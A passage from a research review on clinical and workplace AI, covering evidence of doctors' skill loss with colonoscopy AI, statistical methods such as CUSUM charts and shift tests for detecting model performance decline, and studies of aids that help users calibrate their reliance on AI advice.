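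The survey can't separate these explanations, because it doesn't follow the same people or measure how well the tools perform. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that respondents choose to take part and may not represent developers in general, and that the question about use changed in 2025. The mix of users has probably changed too. When 44% of developers used AI, most of those users were presumably enthusiasts, and later users may have been more sceptical from the start.

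A newer survey suggests that developers also see less benefit from AI than they used to. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a yearly survey by the software company Atlassian, in which the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26%. Only 28% reported noticeably less friction in their work than before AI. These figures are self-reported. Developers may have started to count the time they spend on corrections, or to compare their current week with last year's AI-assisted week instead of with work done by hand.

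### Repeated false alarms

In medicine, the opposite worry is alarm fatigue, in which staff who receive many false alarms respond more slowly, less carefully or not at all. For the four-hour predictions of Epic's sepsis model, only 2 to 4% of alerts were correct, so a nurse would have to check between 25 and 50 alerts to find one true case. At three minutes per alert, that would take 75 to 150 minutes. Ignoring most of these alerts could be reasonable, but a nurse who has stopped looking at them will not find out if an update makes them more accurate.

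A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), gives some evidence of how doctors react when false alarms are part of their daily work. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). The doctors worked first without AI, then with a system that marks possible polyps on the screen, then without it again. With AI, the seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 39.5% of patients, up from 31.9%. The six experienced doctors did not improve, finding one in 28.3% of patients before AI and 26.7% with it.

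Pedersen and colleagues think aversion to the system may have kept experienced doctors from using it effectively. Some doctors found its sound signal especially disturbing. The boxes it draws on the screen were less annoying, though false markings could be exhausting. Alarm fatigue is only one possible explanation, because experienced doctors may have found the same polyps unaided. The trial measured what doctors and AI found together, not the system's own accuracy or how many correct markings doctors dismissed.

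### Colonoscopy without AI after AI arrived

Skill loss can be measured if people sometimes work without the system. Four Polish clinics introduced AI for finding polyps in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the adenoma detection rate in examinations without AI during the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

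| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

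This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the clinics introduced AI, from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill within three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. Poland had also suspended its national screening programme, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and those patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

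The detection rate with AI on was lower than earlier trials would predict, which is another reason for caution. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the rate by 8.1 percentage points on average. If nothing else had changed in the Polish clinics, the rate with AI should have been about 36%, but it was 25.3%, no better than before AI arrived. Either the AI helped much less than in the trials, or something lowered detection whether AI was on or off. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors in the earlier trials may also have become worse at working without AI, which would have made its benefit look larger than it was. The study didn't measure the AI's own accuracy, so its data can't show which explanation is correct.

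In a letter about the study by Budzyń and colleagues, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish an error of judgement, made at the moment a doctor defers to a wrong suggestion, from a reallocation of skill, in which a doctor practises a task less, because a tool reliably does it, and pays more attention to other things. They consider reallocation harmless as long as the doctor keeps enough ability for times when the automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading". Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant their study to generate a hypothesis, which controlled trials should now test.

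### Later studies in Norway and Japan

The Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. After the AI was removed, the less experienced doctors found polyps in 36.3% of patients and the experienced ones in 27.2%. Neither rate differed clearly from its starting level after Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss, such as a fall from 28% to about 23% for the experienced doctors. It also counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so it would have missed a decline in finding smaller ones.

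In the Polish study, doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while in the Norwegian study they had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues think any loss of ability may fade once people work unaided again. If so, the Polish result would describe a habit of waiting for the AI's markings more than a lasting loss. Eye-tracking research by Troya and colleagues, which both sides of the debate cite, found that doctors' eyes travelled less across the image when AI was on.

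*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese hospital for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. But doctors may improve with practice over such a long period, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

A letter about the Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to tiny, mostly harmless growths and away from dangerous ones. The overall detection rate could rise despite this change in how doctors look. In the data, doctors without AI found more large adenomas than doctors with AI, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. But the study did not assign patients at random, and cancers are usually easier to see than small polyps, so differences between the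 patients may explain at least part of the gap.

The evidence for skill loss among doctors therefore rests mostly on one Polish study, which has serious weaknesses. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, looked for direct evidence and found only that study.

### Lost skill costs most when the AI gets worse

Even a moderate loss of skill can matter a great deal if the AI later deteriorates. Suppose a doctor alone finds a share $h$ of all polyps and the AI finds a share $a$. If they miss polyps independently and the doctor acts on every correct marking, together they find

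$$1-(1-h)(1-a).$$

If lost skill lowers the share of polyps the doctor finds by $\Delta h$, the share the team finds falls by $\Delta h\,(1-a)$, where $1-a$ is the share the AI misses.

| Polyps found out of 100 | Doctor finds 80 alone | Doctor finds 60 alone | Cost of lost skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finds 90 | 98 | 96 | 2 |
| AI finds 60 | 92 | 84 | 8 |
| AI is off | 80 | 60 | 20 |

When the AI finds 90 of every 100 polyps, the doctor's lost skill causes only two extra misses, and a clinic that looks at the combined results of doctor and AI would hardly notice. When the AI finds only 60, the lost skill causes eight extra misses. If a cyberattack or computer failure takes the AI away, a risk that Catherine Menon raises in the Science Media Centre reactions, the lost skill causes 20. The true figures could be worse, because doctors who wait for the AI's markings will tend to miss the same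 polyps as the AI.

Lost skill can also make the AI's decline last longer, because when doctors are less accurate, their disagreements with the AI are a weaker sign that it is wrong. If the AI misses polyps that the doctors can no longer find themselves, they may not disagree with it at all.

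## How can a loss of performance be detected in time?

Doctors who have lost some of their own skill may not notice when an AI system gets worse, so a hospital needs a way to detect a decline that doesn't depend on them. The most direct way is to compare the system's predictions with the correct answers. But the answers may arrive weeks or months later, and people keep relying on the system in the meantime. A hospital can also watch for warning signs it can measure immediately, such as changes in the inputs, the model's outputs or how users respond. But many of these changes are harmless, and a serious loss of performance may not cause any of them.

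### Counting errors with CUSUM

Even a stable model's performance varies from week to week. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends that hospitals use control charts, a tool from factory quality control, to distinguish this normal variation from real change. A control chart plots a statistic over time and raises an alarm when it crosses a limit.

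The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up small deviations, so a lasting rise in errors becomes visible even if no single week looks unusual. Its rule is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - k).$$

Here t numbers the cases in order, and $x_t$ is 1 if the model was wrong on case t and 0 if it was right. μ is the normal error rate, and k is an allowance for deviations too small to matter. $S_t$ is the running sum after case t, which starts at 0 and raises an alarm when it reaches a chosen level. The sum can't fall below zero, because a long run of right answers could then push it so low that a later decline would go unnoticed.

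Suppose a model is normally wrong on 10% of cases, k is 0.05 and the alarm level is 3. Each wrong answer adds 0.85 to the sum and each right answer subtracts 0.15. Four wrong answers in a row trigger an alarm, while six right answers cancel one error. At the normal error rate, the sum tends to fall by 0.05 per case and stays near zero most of the time. If the error rate rises to 25%, the sum grows by an average of 0.10 per case, which suggests an alarm after about 30 cases. The exact average delay is slightly shorter, about 27 cases, mainly because the sum cannot fall below zero.

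The hospital can check the model on these 30 cases only once it knows the correct answers. If it has 20 cases a week and learns each answer four weeks later, the alarm sounds five and a half weeks after the decline began, and doctors will have used the model on about 80 more patients. By then the model has been wrong in about 28 of 110 cases, compared with 11 at its normal rate. A better chart could shorten the delay by at most a week and a half, whereas faster answers could shorten it by four weeks.

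Tracking a substitute outcome can reveal a loss of performance sooner. For a model that predicts whether patients will survive 30 days, Feng and colleagues suggest also checking how well it predicts five-day survival. A drop in five-day performance would be an early sign of trouble, although the two measures may not change together.

### Setting the alarm level

A lower alarm level detects a decline sooner but causes more false alarms. The table gives the approximate average number of labelled cases before an alarm in the example.

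| Alarm level | Error rate stays at 10% | Error rate rises to 13% | Error rate rises to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 340 | 140 | 27 |
| 5 | 2,400 | 460 | 47 |

At level 3, the hospital would get a false alarm about every 17 weeks. Raising the level to 5 reduces this to about one every two years and delays the detection of a large decline by only a week. That seems worthwhile when the answers already take four weeks.

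Small declines are harder to detect. With k at 0.05, the sum tends to rise only when the error rate exceeds 15%, so an alarm at 13% would require a chance cluster of errors. It would come sooner on average than a false alarm, but a single alarm would be weak evidence that anything had changed. A smaller k would make the chart more sensitive to such declines, but it would also produce more false alarms unless the hospital raised the alarm level.

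A change in the mix of patients can also set off an alarm. A ward that admits sicker people may see more errors even if the model handles each kind of patient as well as before. Analysts can allow for this by replacing μ with the error rate expected for each patient. *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* reports simulations of charts designed to give one false alarm per 400 normal cases. Charts that ignored differences between cases gave a false alarm every 270 to 300 cases in two of three scenarios, while the adjusted charts stayed close to 400.

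An alarm shows that the recorded error rate has probably changed, but the cause still needs investigation. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, a study of newborn health, recommends checking the accuracy of the data first. For a model that guides treatment, the next step is to check whether doctors have prevented the events it predicted.

### Warning signs that need no answers

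The simplest warning signs come from telemetry, an automatic record of how the system is running, such as how many inputs are missing and how late they arrive. In the four hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed, missing inputs tracked the decline in calibration more closely than changes in the patients did. CUSUM also works for missing data if $x_t$ is 1 when a blood value is missing. If the share of missing values rose from 10% to 25%, the chart in the example would raise an alarm after a week and a half, because nobody has to wait for patients' outcomes. However, telemetry can't detect a change in what a value means if the value still arrives on time.

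A second method compares recent inputs with those from the validation period. For a single number, such as age, analysts can compare the two distributions directly. Images are harder, so a neural network first turns each one into a list of numbers. A common test then measures the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{\kappa(a,a')} + \overline{\kappa(b,b')} - 2\,\overline{\kappa(a,b)}.$$

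The function κ measures how similar two images are, from near 0 for very different images to 1 for identical ones. A bar means an average over pairs. The first term is the average similarity between two old images, the second between two new ones, and the third between an old and a new one. If old and new images come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero. To see whether a larger value could be due to chance, analysts shuffle the images between the two groups many times and recalculate the value each time.

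Analysts can also compare the model's outputs over time. If a model used to flag 10% of patients and now flags 20%, something has changed, although the cause may be the patients, the equipment or the data connection.

A model's stated confidence can be used to estimate its accuracy. Suppose a well-calibrated model is 95% confident on easy cases and 65% confident on hard ones. If half the cases are easy, its expected accuracy is 80%. If the share of hard cases rises to four in five, expected accuracy falls to 71%, and the hospital can calculate this before it knows any of the correct answers. But the estimate is only as good as the model's calibration, which usually gets worse when conditions change. If the model makes new mistakes with 95% confidence, the estimate will be too high.

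### Why inputs alone cannot reveal concept drift

In pure concept drift, the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same. Suppose a hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis that includes some patients the old one excluded. A model trained on the old definition starts to make more mistakes, even though it receives the same kinds of inputs and gives the same outputs with the same confidence.

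No test on those inputs can detect this change. A test is a rule that turns a batch of inputs into an alarm or no alarm. If the inputs have the same distribution before and after the change, the rule raises alarms equally often in both periods, so every alarm it gives is a coincidence. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves a version of this for methods that combine predicted errors. The general limit is

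$$|P_{\text{after}}(\text{alarm}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{alarm})| \le \delta,$$

where δ, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two periods give to any set of possible input batches. In pure concept drift, δ is zero. Adding the model's outputs or confidence doesn't help, because a fixed model calculates both from the inputs.

Sanderink also tested the limit on images, using a monitor that averaged the predicted errors across 10,000 pictures. Its AUROC for detecting failure was 0.955 when the pictures themselves had changed, but exactly 0.5, no better than chance, when only their correct labels had changed.

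Methods that use only inputs can still catch some concept drift, because in practice the inputs often change at the same time. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out that such methods depend on this assumption. Where it fails, detection requires at least partial information about the answers. Sanderink studied a model that ranks up to 100 US stocks by their expected returns over the next 20 trading days. Averaging predicted errors barely distinguished the model's bad days from its good ones, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A CUSUM chart based on returns from the first part of each forecast period reached 0.796. When the market broke suddenly, alarms based on this partial information came a median of 25 trading days earlier than those based on a slow average of the final results.

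### Large changes that do no harm

A monitor can also raise an alarm about a harmless shift, such as a change in an input the model doesn't use. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, which covered the arrival of Covid-19 in chest X-rays, found that a model's performance was a poor guide to whether its inputs had drifted. A hospital should therefore not assume that input drift and a loss of performance occur together.

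Statistical significance doesn't separate harmful changes from harmless ones, because it depends heavily on the number of cases. Suppose patients' average age rises from 60 to 61, with a standard deviation of 20 years. With 200 patients in each period, a test will usually miss the change. With 10,000 in each, it will almost certainly detect a significant difference, even though one extra year may not affect anyone's prediction. A busy hospital that investigates every significant result may therefore spend time on many harmless changes.

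*Request-and-Reverify* (2018) proposes first running a test that needs no labels, and asking for correct answers only if that test raises an alarm. This suits tasks where an expert can supply the answer quickly, such as reading an X-ray. Suppose a radiologist checks 50 recent cases and the hospital acts if the model was wrong on nine or more. If the model's error rate is still its normal 10%, the hospital would act needlessly about 6% of the time. If the error rate has risen to 25%, the hospital would detect the decline about 91% of the time. The first test can miss a decline, as it does in pure concept drift, so the hospital would still need to check some cases at random.

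### Covariate shift or prevalence shift?

An alarm is more useful if it also indicates what to do. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) show in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that confusing covariate shift with prevalence shift can lead to the wrong repair. Suppose a model that used to flag 10% of chest X-rays now flags 20%. If pneumonia has become more common (prevalence shift), the hospital should adjust the model's probabilities upwards, because the same X-ray is now more likely to come from someone who is ill. If a new scanner makes healthy lungs look cloudy (covariate shift), the probabilities are already too high, and raising them further would make them worse. The hospital should instead correct the new scanner's images or retrain the model on some of them.

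Their method works without the correct answers. It first compares the images and the model's outputs with those from validation. If either has changed, it estimates from the outputs how common the disease now is and selects a new reference set with the same share of ill patients. If the images no longer differ from this adjusted set, the method reports a prevalence shift. If they still differ, there must be a covariate shift, and the method reports a mixture of the two if the adjustment has removed an earlier difference in the outputs.

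Roschewitz and colleagues tested whether comparing model outputs or the images themselves could detect shifts in chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. They created the shifts by changing which images went into each test set. Comparing outputs worked best for prevalence shifts, and comparing images worked best for covariate shifts. With 250 mammography examinations, comparing outputs detected only 25% of scanner changes, while nearly all of the image comparisons detected at least 80%. Changes in the share of women among chest X-ray patients hardly affected the outputs, which suggests that some shifts found in the images may not have mattered for detecting pneumonia. However, similar outputs don't guarantee similar accuracy.

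The complete method correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. For scanner changes, it averaged 89% with 500 images, or 250 examinations for mammograms. Mixed shifts were harder to identify, at 85% with 1,000 images. When nothing had changed, the tests gave false alarms about 5% of the time on most datasets, so a hospital that ran them weekly would expect two or three a year for each model.

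The method cannot report concept drift, so a hospital could receive a correct report of "no shift" while the model was failing. The shifts used to test it were also artificial. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a similar simulation with retinal images, recommends testing such methods on past shifts in a deployed system before using them live.

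### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tried label-free detection on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model estimated a patient's risk of dying in hospital within two weeks, and the monitor applied the MMD test to the model's outputs. In this simulation on past data, they trained the model on records up to 2018 and tested it on records from 2019 and 2020.

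The monitor detected differences between age groups and between patients admitted from different places. It also raised an alarm when a model trained at community hospitals moved to academic ones, but not when a model moved the other way. At one hospital, it detected changes in how often doctors ordered blood tests for heart failure (BNP) and blood clots (D-dimer). It found no shift when laboratories at two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage, and none for the Covid-19 pandemic as a whole. It detected a change in April 2020 only when the researchers looked at 14 days at a time, so pooling data from a long period can hide a short disruption.

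Some of the detected shifts came with large drops in performance for some groups of patients, but an alarm did not show which groups were worse off. After the change in BNP testing, the AUROC fell by 0.26 for people with diseases of the nervous system. After the move from community to academic hospitals, it fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older and rose by 0.07 for younger patients, although another performance measure fell for the younger group.

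Subasri and colleagues then used the alarms to decide when to retrain the model. They report that this worked better than retraining at fixed intervals, and that during the pandemic it raised the AUROC by 0.44 compared with a model that was never updated. That figure appears in the original paper but is very unlikely to be right. Even if the retrained model had been perfect, the unchanged one would have scored 0.56, close to chance. In the same paper, the AUROCs for different groups of diagnoses were between 0.75 and 0.87, and training on data from all the hospitals raised the AUROC by only 0.04. A misplaced decimal point may explain the figure. Until the researchers clarify it, the study supports the claim that alarm-triggered retraining can help but gives little indication of how much.

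Retraining needs correct answers even when the alarm does not. The researchers trained on data from the previous 60 days to allow for the time it takes to learn patients' outcomes. With a label-free alarm, a hospital can learn sooner that it should investigate, restrict or switch off a model, but the alarm can't provide the data needed to retrain it.

### A trial run with chest X-rays

A British feasibility study, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026), combined several warning signs in one system. It monitored two commercial products for reading chest X-rays at two National Health Service organisations. "Federated" means that each site analysed its own images and shared only summary results. The study tested whether the monitoring could run. It used past X-rays, 898 at one site and 564 at the other, so it did not affect patients'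 care. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform.

At the first site, FAMOS flagged 78 of the 898 images (8.7%) as unusual, and most of these had a visible problem such as poor positioning or a medical device in the picture. The flagged share is a poor measure of image quality, however, because the researchers had chosen a threshold that slightly fewer than one image in ten would exceed even in an ordinary set.

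FAMOS also kept CUSUM charts of how often each product reported each finding, adjusted for patients' age and sex. An alarm meant that the odds of a positive result seemed to have doubled or halved. One product had three alarms and the other had one, although neither was updated during the study. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and FAMOS did not correct for running many charts. If the products had 40 findings between them, each with one chart for increases and one for decreases, about four false alarms would be expected across the 80 charts.

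The third part measured how often readers accepted the AI's results. Four readers at each site reviewed 180 X-rays each over ten sessions. Agreement with the AI stayed level among the experienced radiographers at the first site. Among the doctors in specialist training at the second, the fitted trend rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the last. Luis and colleagues note that, because nobody recorded the correct answers, this rise could mean either growing over-reliance or well-founded trust. None of the readers' individual CUSUM charts crossed its limit.

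The study's platform deleted raw monitoring records after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted those from the second site, so they could report image quality and AI findings for the first site only. Under the same 30-day limit, a hospital that learns patients' outcomes after two months could not check what a monitor had recorded when the errors began.

### Losses in small groups

*TRIAGE* warns that overall figures can stay stable while a system fails for a small group of patients. If a group makes up 5% of cases and the model's error rate for it rises from 10% to 40%, the overall error rate rises only from 10% to 11.5%, and the CUSUM chart in the earlier example would not tend to climb.

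A separate chart for this group would raise an alarm after about 12 of its cases. But only one of the 20 patients each week belongs to the group, so the alarm would take about 12 weeks, plus the four-week wait for answers. Pooling data from several hospitals would shorten this if the cause affected all of them, as a change by the model's provider might, but not if the cause were a fault in one hospital's scanner.

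Separate charts for many groups also produce more false alarms. If a hospital tests 20 groups and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one. Stricter tests reduce this risk but further delay alarms for the small groups. Hospitals therefore have to choose which groups to monitor, for example those that errors would harm most.

### Do users give an earlier warning?

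Users react to a system's output straight away, by rejecting a diagnosis, rewriting a draft or complaining to the IT department, while the correct answer may not be known for weeks. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends that hospitals record how often users override a system and how long they take to respond. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five professional societies, suggests comparing the AI's result with the radiologist's final report as a stand-in for accuracy.

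Whether this gives an earlier warning depends on the label delay. In the earlier example, the doctor is right 80% of the time, the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, and their mistakes are independent. The table shows how long a hospital with 20 cases a week would need to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| | Before | After | Cases needed | Time needed |
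|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's errors, known after four weeks | 10% | 30% | about 25 | just over 5 weeks |
| Disagreements, known at once | 26% | 38% | about 95 | just under 5 weeks |

The two methods are almost equally fast here. If the correct answers arrived after a week, counting errors would be much faster, and if they took a year, counting disagreements would be. But disagreements are a poor warning if the doctor and the model make the same mistakes, or if the doctor has started to accept the model's answers without checking.

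Override rates can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Users may be busier, or a new screen may make it easier to reject a suggestion. And where staff already dismiss nearly every alert, the override rate can hardly rise.

There is little evidence that users' behaviour gives an earlier warning. No study appears to have recorded overrides, edits or complaints in a deployed system and checked whether they changed before the measured error rate rose. FAMOS collected rejections but had no correct answers to compare them with. The best examples are incidents such as the 2025 faults in Anthropic's Claude models, which complaints helped reveal. These incidents show that complaints can add information, but they don't include declines that nobody complained about or complaints made when there was no fault.

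According to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, formal reports of harm will probably not be enough to detect a loss of performance in medical AI, because people seldom report problems with medical devices. If an AI reported normal X-rays without a radiologist, nobody would be there to disagree with it, so the article suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the AI has called normal.

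## What helps people adjust their reliance when conditions change?

After a monitor raises an alarm, the doctor or customer using the system must still decide whether to accept its next answer. Designers have tried to help with confidence displays, warnings, training and forced pauses. Such an aid works if people accept fewer wrong answers and still benefit from the right ones. The second condition is easy to overlook, but without it, an aid that made people ignore the system entirely would count as a success.

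Take 100 yes-or-no cases in which a user's first answer differs from the AI's, and suppose the AI is right in 60 of them.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 60% | 40% | 60 |
| Aid that makes users cautious about everything | 40% | 20% | 56 |
| Aid that helps users spot wrong advice | 60% | 20% | 68 |

Both aids halve over-reliance, but the first leaves users worse off. It could still be worth using if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. Liu, whose reanalysis of older experiments supplied the chess results, found this trade-off among non-experts judging art. Those who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42).

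### Confidence displays

A system can show how closely each case resembles its training data. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, built such a score for three models that assess skin lesions from images, lung sounds from recordings and Parkinson's disease from movement data. Their "confidence score" measures how familiar the input is, not how likely the answer is to be right. It runs from 0 to 100, and about 95% of ordinary cases score at least 90.

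In an online study, 192 people saw simulated results with and without the score. They trusted results with a high score more and results with a low score less. The score had a weaker effect on whether they would base a medical decision on the result. The cases were hypothetical, and the study did not measure whether people's decisions were right.

The score's reliability depends on how well the detection method recognises unfamiliar inputs. When Park and colleagues gave the skin model photographs of faces, it classified every one as a vascular lesion, and the two better detection methods flagged at least 95% of them as unfamiliar. On a second collection of skin images, where the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 74%, the same methods flagged only 10% and 26%. Depending on the method, 90% or 74% of these images would therefore have scored 90 or more, which would have reassured users even though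 the model was wrong on about a quarter of the collection.

Many systems display a different number, the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct for a misleading estimate. The 200 participants each completed 50 trials. On each trial, they saw an AI's answer to a question about moving dots and its stated confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and then found out whether they had judged correctly. The dots gave no useful clue, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence meant.

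| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1 to 10 | Correct judgements, trials 41 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Centred correctly | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with an equation for v, the accuracy a person expects when the AI states confidence c:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

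The intercept b is the person's general trust in the AI, and the slope w is how much weight they give to its stated confidence. The equation has the same form as the one for the calibration slope, so a person who learns the right b and w does mentally what an analyst does when recalibrating a model. Participants began by expecting the AI to be right about 65% of the time when it stated 50% confidence. After each result, they adjusted b and w in proportion to how much the result differed from what they expected. Reversed confidence requires a negative w, and 44% of the people in that group never learned the pattern, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

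Conditions were unusually good for learning what the AI's confidence meant. An ideal observer would have used it to tell right answers from wrong ones in 97% of cases, and its meaning stayed the same throughout. Doctors who learn patients' outcomes four weeks later would be learning what the confidence display meant when they saw those patients, which may have changed since.

Some failures of confidence can't be corrected this way. Suppose that after a shift a model states 90% confidence on every case and is right on 70%. A user or an engineer can learn to read 90% as 70%, which is accurate but doesn't show which answers are wrong. Rabanser (2025) makes the general point in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that better calibration alone can't fix errors in how a model ranks its answers from most to least certain. Both calibration and ranking got worse in the hospital systems that Kopanitsa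 followed, so a confidence display can become less helpful just as users need it more.

### Warnings on unusual cases

A warning can draw attention to the few cases that need it. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues hypothesize that people correct an AI's predictions by too similar an amount on ordinary and unusual cases. Suppose a sales forecast is 10 units too low for ordinary products and 50 too low for unusual ones. A manager who adds 20 to every forecast ends up 10 units too high on ordinary products and 30 too low on unusual ones. A warning on the unusual products would show the manager which forecasts need a larger correction.

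Whether users can take such warnings seriously depends on how many are false. If 50 of 1,000 cases are unusual, and a detector flags 26% of these and 5% of the ordinary ones, it gives about 60 warnings, of which only 13 concern unusual cases. It misses the other 37 unusual cases, and users may take the lack of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong. Even if the detector caught every unusual case, it would give nearly as many false warnings as true ones if it still flagged 5% of ordinary cases.

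### Telling users how good the system is

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people are better off knowing an AI's accuracy. The 545 participants read transcripts of a 1950s television show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Each participant guessed who the real person was in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five, and told about half of the participants how many.

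| AI's accuracy | Participants told? | Guesses switched to the AI's | Change in participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 22% | −5 points |
| 20% | Yes | 14% | about 0 |
| 40% | No | 24% | −2 points (not significant) |
| 40% | Yes | 17% | +2 points (not significant) |
| 60% | No | 25% | about +10 points |
| 60% | Yes | 23% | about +10 points |

Disclosure passes both tests here, because it prevented the harm from the worst AI and did no harm with the best one. Participants who received no accuracy figure expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time, whichever version they had. Disclosing the figure therefore changed people's behaviour only when the AI was worse than they expected.

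The benefit of disclosure is less certain than it appears in the table. With the worst AI, both groups ended with almost the same accuracy, 26% without disclosure and 25% with it. The uninformed group lost 5 points because it had started higher, possibly by chance. Some people also switched to the AI's answers even though they knew it was right only one time in five, which is worse than guessing.

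The participants also received an accuracy figure for the exact five cases in front of them. An outdated figure of 60%, from before the AI's accuracy fell to 20%, would only have confirmed what they already believed.

An overall performance figure is also of little use when a system has failed on one kind of case but still works on the rest. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested telling people how an AI performs on particular subgroups of cases. Its studies, in which 225 participants detected fake reviews or classified satellite images or birds, found that these descriptions can improve the combined accuracy of people and AI. After conditions change, someone would have to retest the AI on the subgroups and rewrite the descriptions.

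### Training people to find mistakes

He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, hoped that people would judge a system better after examining its mistakes. Their 234 participants decided whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time and highlighted the words that had influenced it most. Between two rounds of ten reviews, most participants did a debugging exercise in which they said whether the AI was right about eight more reviews, corrected its highlighting, and then saw the solution.

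| Participants who did the exercise | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI when it was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

After the debugging exercise, participants benefited less from correct advice and were no better at resisting wrong advice. A likely reason is that the AI was wrong in half of the exercise's examples, which made it look much worse than it was. Participants had underestimated it even before the exercise, and those who saw its failures first showed the clearest drop in reliance. However, He and colleagues found that the changes in the debugging groups did not differ significantly from those in a group that did no debugging, so the exercise may not have caused the decline.

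People can also get better at judging their own performance without making better use of advice. Liu reanalysed an experiment in which 249 people solved logic problems with AI advice, some of them after a tutorial about their own mistakes in self-assessment. Among tutorial participants who initially misjudged their performance, the average error in self-assessment fell by about a third. Part of that improvement would be expected even without a tutorial, because people selected for large errors usually make smaller ones the next time.

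When the AI's advice was wrong, the tutorial made no clear difference to the share of final answers that were right. Liu estimates the effect at −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8.9 to 6.0), so a small benefit remains possible. Measuring only self-assessment would have made the tutorial look successful.

### Explanations and pauses that depend on trust

In the Paderborn experiments, a general instruction to stay cautious did not improve performance. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried helping users only when their trust was especially low or high. People with a university degree answered science questions, and doctors made diagnoses from written symptoms. On each of 30 problems, participants gave an initial answer, saw a simulated AI's advice and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the solution, and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

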